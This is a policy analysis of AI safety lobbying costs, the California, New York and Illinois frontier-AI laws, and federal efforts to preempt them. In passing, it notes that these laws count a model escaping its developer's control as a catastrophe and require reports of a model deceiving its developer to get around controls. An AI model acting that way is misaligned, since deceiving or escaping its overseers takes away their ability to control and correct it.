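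A record of political giving was enough, even though the emails did not say that anyone had given to that particular member. This suggests that a safety group whose supporters have made modest gifts doesn't need to match a super PAC's spending to get a senior meeting. Industry lobbyists can use the same advantage, and a company like Meta probably gets such meetings anyway.

Better access did not visibly change policy. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share of each group, which is too few to show an effect either way. In an earlier laboratory experiment, which 50CAN also describes, 69 House staffers arranging a mock schedule favored constituents but not PAC contributors. The field experiment is more convincing because the offices were making real decisions. Neither study covered state legislators, who may be easier to meet without having donated because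 their districts are smaller.

### An estimate of the cost of changing a vote

*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the Bergan experiments to estimate the cost of changing the outcome of a vote by having constituents write to legislators. It reduces the effects found in the experiments, uses congressional records to estimate how often a small shift would change a result, and scales the cost by population. For Congress, it also doubles the cost because federal issues attract more messages.

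| Legislature | Median cost of changing an outcome | 90% range | Expected cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million | $1,300 |
| California | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million | $9,300 |
| Congress | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million | $170,000 |

The last column uses the essay's separate estimates of average effect per dollar, which give more weight to the chance that messages work very well. By either measure, changing a vote costs 18 or 19 times as much in Congress as in California.

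That ratio depends heavily on the method. Scaling costs by population makes a large legislature expensive almost by definition, and no experiment has tested whether this scaling is right. The costs are also mostly the value of volunteers' time, so a group with committed supporters would spend less cash. The essay's ranges for California and Congress overlap, so the true gap could be small.

The model also assumes that the bill reaches a vote close enough to change. In California, where Democrats hold a large majority, a committee chair or the governor may be a greater obstacle than the floor vote. In Congress, most bills never get a vote. The figures best suit a modest campaign on a close vote that is already scheduled. The author doubts that spending $3.1 million on messages would reliably get a California bill passed.

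### Influencing federal agencies

Federal agencies can't accept campaign donations, but companies can give money to causes that matter to the president, who runs the agencies. According to the Campaign Legal Center, President Trump dropped the customary limits on gifts to his inaugural committee, and the AI industry and other businesses gave millions. Such gifts may help a company gain access to the White House, but influencing an agency's detailed decisions usually takes more specialized work.

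When an agency proposes a binding rule, it normally has to publish the text, accept public comments and answer the significant ones. A judge can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, so a detailed comment can also support a later lawsuit. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended its practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which gave courts more freedom to reject those interpretations and helps whichever side opposes a new rule.

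Agency work has a tax advantage for donors. The limits on lobbying by ordinary charities cover legislation but not agency rules, so a charity can use tax-deductible gifts to file comments, advise officials and sue.

Agencies often have few people who understand advanced AI, while companies can hire former officials who know how an agency works. Tanglis and O'Grady give an example from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which strongly influences how data centers get electricity. A former chairman's consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition in talks over the electricity market that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C. None of that work has to appear in lobbying reports.

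Appropriations are the main way Congress controls an agency without changing the law. A group that can't get a new mandate for an agency may still persuade an appropriations subcommittee to pay for more engineers. Congress usually has to renew the money every year, so the group has to lobby for it again each year.

### How long agency victories last

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden in 2023. Public Citizen counted 323 lobbyists working to influence the White House on AI in the first quarter of that year and 921 in the fourth, when Biden signed a broad executive order on the subject.

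President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after Biden issued it. The department had not finished a permanent rule, so safety advocates who had counted on the reporting requirement lost it immediately.

The institute survived, but the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, removing "safety" from the name and putting more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. Voluntary testing remained part of its work. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let it test new models before release, and Congress had provided up to $10 million for it. An office with technical staff and uses that both parties value was harder to abolish than an executive order, though a new administration could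 still change its priorities. Because its budget was small, a few million extra dollars from Congress could have let it test substantially more.

Formal rules can also lose their effect quickly, because an agency can stop enforcing a rule without waiting to repeal it, which normally takes time. In January 2025 the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

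Industry benefited from the same flexibility. Nvidia spent nearly $5 million on federal lobbying in 2025, about seven times as much as the year before, and the administration agreed that year to let it sell two previously restricted chips to China. The lobbying may have made little difference, since Nvidia's chief executive had also made the case to Trump in person and the government was to receive a share of the sales. A later president could restrict the chips again.

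A statute would have been more durable than the Commerce Department's export restrictions, which the department could loosen without a vote in Congress, but passing one required both chambers to agree. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill with a provision that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to countries such as China. Nvidia lobbied against the provision, and negotiators left it out of the final law.

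## What state campaigns have achieved in California, New York and elsewhere

California and New York have enacted laws on the most capable AI models, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The California and New York laws require much less than the bills that safety groups originally supported. California's governor vetoed one bill, and New York's governor signed another only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

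### SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety plans before training, build in a way to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee developers and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The California Senate Rules Committee summarizes these terms in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the successor bill.

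Three nonprofits sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and the youth-led group Encode Justice. In California, sponsoring a bill means helping to develop it and organizing support for it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account, credits the three groups with many of the bill's details. Lobbying records don't show who ultimately paid for the campaign.

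The opponents included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. Venture capital firms also opposed the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told Pluribus News that the firms had mobilized a network of AI companies and that this made the opposition look larger than it was.

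The disclosed sums are large but hard to connect to SB 1047. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that Google spent $10 million in California in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, while OpenAI spent nearly $140,000. Much of Google's money went to opposing journalism legislation. LAist reported that groups Google paid that summer ran ads against two journalism bills and spent almost all of their third-quarter budgets on Washington advertising firms.

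The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Newsom agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that rested on evidence and could change with the technology. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide and noted that 32 of Forbes's top 50 AI companies were in California. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they have not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

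### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy on frontier models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started small, with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. The whistleblower protections were a safe start because Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little against them in their long letters opposing SB 1047, as Local News Matters reported in *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

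The Senate passed this narrow version 37 to 0 in May 2025. The experts published their report in June, and in July Wiener added safety disclosures and incident reporting based on it. Encode AI (2025) described these changes as an expansion of the bill. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, joined by the Secure AI Project.

Most of the cuts came late, in amendments dated September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists them and explains that they addressed opponents' concerns.

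| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue that triggers the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Reportable incidents | Included more cases in which nobody had yet been hurt | Mostly cases that caused harm |
| Whistleblower protections | Covered contractors | Employees who handle safety risks |
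| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| Risk assessments for models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |

The amendments also barred California's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Having more supporters than opponents did not protect the bill from these cuts. The Senate analysis lists 48 organizations in favor, including unions, AI safety groups and the California Democratic Party, and eight against. Anthropic also supported it. But the opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the main technology trade groups, and the governor, who had the final decision, had already vetoed one version. It isn't clear who asked for each change. San Francisco Public Press requested records of Wiener's contacts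 with the industry, but legislative officials declined to release them.

Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California officials in 2025, Google more than $3.5 million, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000. San Francisco Public Press links Anthropic's spending to SB 53, but CalMatters presents it as the company's total for state lobbying that year. The trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 in the first half of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California’s AI Companion Bills*. These figures all cover lobbying on many bills, and legislators considered more than 50 on AI regulation that session.

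The California Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, according to the count available on the day of the vote. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called the law a blueprint for other states.

### The RAISE Act

Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said that the leading AI companies received a draft months before the bill was introduced. Some suggested detailed changes. Several venture capital groups in California offered no edits, Bores said, and later became some of the biggest spenders against the bill.

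The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their models, even if they had no revenue. It barred them from releasing a model if their own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Labor groups, some startups and investors, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and polls put support among New Yorkers at 84%. San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favor. Late in the campaign, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organized a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul from more than 150 parents. None of these accounts includes the supporters' total spending.

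More is public about the opponents' spending. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York. It also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills. Transformer put the total at no less than $300,000. Google users saw the network's ads against the act more than six million times. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

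Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) described how the industry turned to the governor after losing in the legislature. Hochul had until the end of the year to act, which gave both sides six months to lobby her. Both also helped raise money for her reelection. San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reports that Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000. Hochul later raised money in San Francisco with help from the head of the industry group Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future. No public evidence shows that either event affected the bill.

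Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, only after legislators agreed to amend it. In her signing memo, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment replaced the entire text. San Francisco Public Press estimates that about 95% of the provisions taken from SB 53 match California's wording. Gounardes said Hochul's office insisted on California's approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

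The release ban was dropped, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%. A test based on $500 million in annual revenue replaced the one based on training costs. Transformer had given Safe Superintelligence, founded by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a developer that the original test might cover and a revenue test would miss.

### How governors shaped the bills

A California governor can only sign or veto a bill as passed, so bargaining has to happen before the final vote. Newsom's 2024 veto therefore influenced SB 53 from the start. Wiener based the bill on the governor's expert report and cut it further before sending it to Newsom.

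In New York, the governor and legislators can bargain over a bill after it passes. The governor can offer to sign it if legislators promise to pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment, early the next year. Legislators could have broken their promise on the RAISE Act and let the original version take effect, but they would then have had little hope of a similar deal on their next bill. They passed the amendment, and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

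This arrangement favors a well-funded opponent, which can lose the votes in both chambers and still get much of what it wants from the governor. Safety donors therefore can't judge a state by its legislature alone. Newsom's final term ends in January 2027, so any bill to strengthen or weaken SB 53 after that will go to a different governor.

### What the two laws require

The California and New York laws both apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have extra duties. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's statute, and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains New York's final text.

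The laws aim to prevent catastrophes, which they define as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. An AI model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

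| | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish | A safety framework, reviewed yearly | The same, described "in detail" |
| With each new frontier model | All covered developers publish a basic report; large ones add summaries of risk assessments and any outside testing | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
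| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Where incident reports go | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
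| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous abilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects its models from theft. It also has to cover models the company uses only internally. The laws let the company set its own standards, but the company must follow its framework once it is published, and in California it can be penalized for breaking it.

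The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company it could apply to. The largest developers earn many times more, so they probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit from an injured customer than about the fine.

San Francisco Public Press argues that the late changes turned both laws from early warning systems into records of disasters. That is largely right. Developers have to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. But even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers also have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from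 models they use internally.

New York's law could become stricter without another vote because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under it. California's agencies have much less freedom to change requirements. New York also charges large developers fees to cover its new office's costs, according to BillTrack50. California protects employees who report dangers, which New York's final act doesn't do.

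### What a law costs

Nobody has published a full budget for any of the three campaigns. CalMatters reports that TechEquity, a comparable nonprofit whose sister organization supported SB 53, spent nearly $200,000 on all its state issue advocacy in 2025. If each of SB 53's three sponsors spent that much on the bill, and TechEquity and Anthropic devoted their whole state budgets to it, the campaign would have cost about $1 million. SB 53 also depended on the fight over SB 1047, which led to the expert report. Adding another $1 million for that fight brings the total to about $2 million for one law.

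This is a rough guess, and the true figure could be half as much or several times higher. Lobbying reports leave out research, polling and most volunteer time, and they list spending by client rather than by bill. They also leave out donations that officials request for nonprofits. CalMatters found that Meta made 34 such donations in 2025, totaling $1.2 million, at the request of California officials including Newsom. Google gave $10,000 at Wiener's request three months before SB 53 passed. Newsom's spokesman said the payments don't influence decisions.

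New York's records are even less useful for estimating what the supporters spent. The only large sum visible on their side is the $250,000 from the October fundraiser, and the donors may have had other reasons to support Hochul.

Counting laws also overstates the value of the second one. By the time Hochul signed the final RAISE Act, California's SB 53 already covered the same companies and required nearly the same documents. New York added faster incident reports, higher fines for repeat violations, and a regulator that can write rules. A New York campaign that cost as much as California's would have produced a much smaller change.

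California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53, and reported that it could not do the work without new funding. Safety groups may therefore need to lobby for enforcement funding in the state budget after the law has passed.

### Why one state's law can affect the whole country

A state's laws can cover any company that does business there, so a single large state has considerable influence over the national market for frontier AI. A developer could in theory keep its models out of California, but it would lose some of its most valuable customers and would still be subject to the state's laws if it had offices there.

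Companies also have good reasons to follow one policy everywhere. A safety framework on a public website is available to readers in Ohio as well as California. Training and testing a separate model for each state would cost far more than meeting the strictest state's requirements once. Companies can still follow some AI rules in one state only. For example, a chatbot can check a user's location and turn on extra protections for children in that state. State law has the widest reach when it covers what happens before release, because customers everywhere get the same model.

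Courts have long read Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as also restricting states, even when Congress has not acted. A state generally can't favor its own businesses over out-of-state ones. Courts may also strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits.

The Supreme Court applied these rules to a California law in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The law bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all its pork, so the law's costs fell mostly on farmers in other states. The producers argued that a state may not control business practices beyond its borders in this way. All nine justices rejected the idea that such effects automatically invalidate a law.

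The justices disagreed about weighing a state law's burdens against its benefits. Five dismissed that part of the case, though for different reasons, while the other four would have let it continue. A company could therefore still bring a similar claim against a state AI law, but it would struggle to win one against SB 53, because the law treats California and out-of-state companies alike and publishing safety documents costs little compared with training a frontier model.

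New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. That makes it somewhat safer from such challenges than California's SB 53, whose definitions have no geographic limit. A developer with no customers, staff or operations in California would have the strongest case against SB 53, but few companies able to train a frontier model are likely to fit that description.

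### Illinois and the spread to other states

Illinois lawmakers passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act almost unanimously in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The act follows the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a company is following its own safety policies.

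California's legislators had removed audits from SB 53 ten months earlier, so the Illinois campaign won back something that safety groups had lost in Sacramento. If companies follow one policy nationwide, the audits could benefit people outside Illinois too. The Illinois campaign also suggests that a weak first law can be worth passing, because Illinois legislators could begin with a text that two governors had already accepted and argue only about what to add.

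Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Pritzker presented the act as part of a push for states to create a national framework themselves. Only three states have such laws so far, and Colorado and Utah have retreated under federal pressure.

### Whether developers have changed their conduct

There is little public evidence so far that these laws have made frontier models safer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The American Prospect reports that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, lists the RAISE Act as a business risk in its corporate filings. That suggests the company expects the law to burden it, but doesn't show that it has changed how it tests models.

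California's first incident summary, due in 2027, will help only a little. It may show how often models act without human direction or help attack infrastructure, but will not name the models involved (Johnson, 2025). Comparing the frameworks companies published before and after 2026 would be a better test, particularly for developers that had published little before then.

The lack of evidence fits a common objection that the laws mostly require what the leading developers already did. California's statute acknowledges that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. In a press release, Senator Scott Wiener's office agreed that SB 53 turns voluntary commitments into law, but argued that this creates "a level playing field". A careful company no longer has to worry that a rival will save time by publishing nothing. Bores made a similar case for the RAISE Act, telling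 Transformer that companies had not kept to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House and had released models without public safety documents.

This reply is convincing but incomplete. A company that breaks its own framework now risks a fine. But the company can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws therefore work better against companies that break their promises than against those that promise very little. Illinois's auditors will have the same difficulty, because they check each company against its own policies.

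Another objection is that state rules burden small companies. Opponents of SB 1047 warned that compliance costs could cripple startups, and the American Innovators Network made similar arguments in New York, according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025). The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, warned that the original RAISE Act would effectively stop developers from releasing frontier open-source models in the state.

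The final laws address most of the concerns about startups and open-source developers. Supporters of SB 53 estimated that training a model above the computing threshold costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which very few startups can afford. A developer that crosses the threshold but has less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish the basic report, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, in California, respect whistleblowers' rights. New York's amendment also removed the release ban, which most threatened open-source developers. The threshold could reach smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, but California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027.

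Differences between states matter more for the large developers that the laws cover. So far these companies can mostly comply by following the strictest rule, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. That will become harder if more states add their own audits, forms and definitions. Regulators in both California and New York may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, provided the federal standard is at least about as strict.

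## How federal preemption can cancel state laws

A single act of Congress could cancel SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, however much their supporters spent to pass them. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress, the White House and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have tried to override state AI laws or make them easier to override. By late November 2026 they had not obtained a statute or court ruling overriding such laws, but Colorado had weakened its AI law and Utah had dropped an AI bill after federal officials opposed them.

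### How federal law displaces state law

Express preemption occurs when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it overrides. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, contains an express preemption clause that would stop states from imposing certain duties on AI developers.

Congress can also displace state law without such a clause. In field preemption, it regulates a subject so thoroughly that courts conclude it left no room for state law. For example, the Commerce Department controls exports of advanced AI chips, so a state that set its own limits on sales to China would probably lose in court. No federal statute regulates AI safety that thoroughly, so field preemption is unlikely to invalidate SB 53 today.

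Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. In 2026, the FTC made this kind of argument about laws like Colorado's AI Act. It said that a state law that pushes a company to alter an AI model's truthful answers could make the company deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

Preemption also varies in how much it leaves to the states. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum that displaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors, proposed this in November 2026. Ceiling preemption bars states from demanding more than federal law does. The version of the act that Trahan and California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July would do this for safety disclosures, audits and incident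 reports.

All of these forms of preemption depend on Congress. Even conflict preemption needs a federal law for the state law to conflict with, although the federal law may be decades old and never mention AI. An agency can override state law with a binding rule if a statute gives it the authority. A president can't override state law by executive order alone, but can tell the Justice Department to sue states, tell agencies to use their existing powers, and put conditions on grants where Congress allows them.

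The Supreme Court held in a 2018 case on sports betting that Congress may not order state legislatures to stop legislating, though it may regulate companies and override state laws that interfere with those regulations. A bill that bans state AI laws and sets no federal rules in their place is therefore easier to challenge than one that gives developers federal duties. Defenders of such a ban could reply that it gives companies a federal right to operate free of state rules.

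### The two attempts of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Republicans used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Reconciliation covers only provisions that affect the budget, so Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

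On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* attributes the vote to a backlash from state attorneys general of both parties, scores of consumer groups, and Democratic and Republican lawmakers. The moratorium had more support than the margin suggests. Congress had been close to passing it, and a shorter version still had a chance until Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise the night before the vote. Many senators who had been willing to accept a moratorium then voted to remove it.

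House Republicans tried again that autumn. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that they were circulating new language. They wanted to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Leaders can add a provision to such a bill that could not get 60 votes in the Senate on its own, and members who dislike it then have to decide whether to hold up military pay to stop it. This attempt also failed, according to Law360, but it showed that opponents of preemption have to watch for new attempts even after winning a vote.

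### What the White House and the FTC have done alone

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, within weeks of the second attempt. The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to fight state AI laws in court. It also denied federal broadband money left over from building networks to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". These details come from Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which covers the response of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group.

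Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argued at the time that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) likewise concluded that only Congress can fully stop the growth of state AI laws. The order itself cannot eliminate a state law, so the task force still has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. A state that lost broadband money could also sue, arguing that Congress never attached this condition to the money.

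SB 53 would be difficult to challenge in such a lawsuit because the claim that it burdens interstate commerce is weak. A developer might have a better chance arguing that the First Amendment protects it from having to publish statements about its products. That argument is separate from preemption, but if it succeeded, it would still invalidate the disclosure rules.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for what it could not do by order. Its legislative framework proposed preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, and replacing them with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists what states would keep:

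- laws that apply to everyone, not just to AI companies
- child safety, consumer protection and fraud laws
- zoning for data centers and other AI infrastructure
- rules for the state government's own use of AI

None of those exceptions clearly protects SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which apply only to AI developers and concern catastrophes. Blackburn's own bill, the Trump America AI Act, was more limited, with separate preemption clauses in some of its titles.

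On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement is also much weaker than a binding rule, because it only explains how the agency reads a statute, and a court can disagree. The theory fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act poorly, because a company can publish a safety framework and report incidents without changing any of its model's answers.

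### Colorado and Utah

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

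The lawsuits were probably not the only cause. When Polis signed the original law, he asked legislators to improve it, and in 2025 they postponed its start. State officials were already unhappy with the law, so they had little reason to pay lawyers to defend it. Colorado kept working on AI regulation, and in August its attorney general proposed rules to implement the new version of the law, according to Proskauer's *State AI Laws*.

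The White House can also stop a state bill without a lawsuit, by pressuring legislators. In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed an AI Transparency Act that would have required developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans. The White House told legislators it opposed the bill, and they dropped it. This kind of pressure should work best where the president's party controls the legislature, since members there may want the president's help or fear a primary challenge.

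Federal pressure has worked much less well elsewhere. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's executive order, and Illinois passed a stricter law almost unanimously the following spring. MultiState found that state AI legislation kept increasing in 2026 despite federal opposition, with bills from both parties. Federal pressure is a reason for safety donors to be cautious about Republican states and about laws that the state's own governor dislikes, but it isn't a strong reason to avoid California or New York.

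### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the first version of their bill on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have set federal rules for frontier developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* found those rules remarkably similar in scope to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but with a much larger role for independent auditors.

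The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum one. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety group that Carson also runs, aimed an advertising campaign at Trahan. The industry group NetChoice objected to the audits, saying they could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

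The sponsors followed the June draft with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House sent it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the June draft's but has no expiration date. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, praised the narrower clause in a statement published by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

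### What the bill would do to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Section 9 of the bill, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) reproduces, says that no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of these areas:

- disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks
- audits or other outside checks related to catastrophic risk
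- reporting safety and security incidents to a government

These are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, and control over how their own governments use AI.

Much depends on the word "new". It could mean duties that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, in which case California and New York could keep enforcing their existing laws but never strengthen them. It could also mean duties beyond those in the federal law, whenever the state adopted them. The sponsors seem to intend something closer to the second meaning. Their *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan in July 2026, describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER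 Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill as taking precedence over "new state laws". A court would start from the text and might give a sponsor's summary little weight, so companies and states could spend years litigating what "new" means.

Trahan changed direction on November 19, when she released a summary of an updated version. It calls for floor preemption, which would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal act does. She said the full text would follow, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

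| | July bill, if "new" means beyond federal duties | July bill, if "new" means adopted later | November proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | States lose them wherever they add to federal duties | Stay | Stay where they are more protective than federal law |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably stay | Stay | Probably stay |
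| New York regulator's power to write stricter rules | Blocked in the three areas | Blocked in the three areas | Survives |
| Illinois's audits | State loses them wherever they add to federal duties | Stay | Stay if more protective than federal audits |
| A stricter state law in 2028 | Blocked in the three areas | Blocked in the three areas | Allowed |

The whistleblower protections probably survive in every version because Section 9 covers what developers disclose, not how they treat employees. This matters because the July bill has no such protections, although the June draft did. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called those protections the draft's best-thought-out provision and pointed out that the new bill lets employees report dangers to the government but doesn't stop their employer from firing them for it.

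A state could perhaps also revive the ban on releasing dangerous models that New York removed from the RAISE Act. Section 9 blocks states from requiring approval before a release, but its list of blocked laws does not include a ban on releasing a model that fails the developer's own tests. A developer would argue that federal law still overrides such a ban because the ban obstructs the federal law's purpose (conflict preemption), and might well win.

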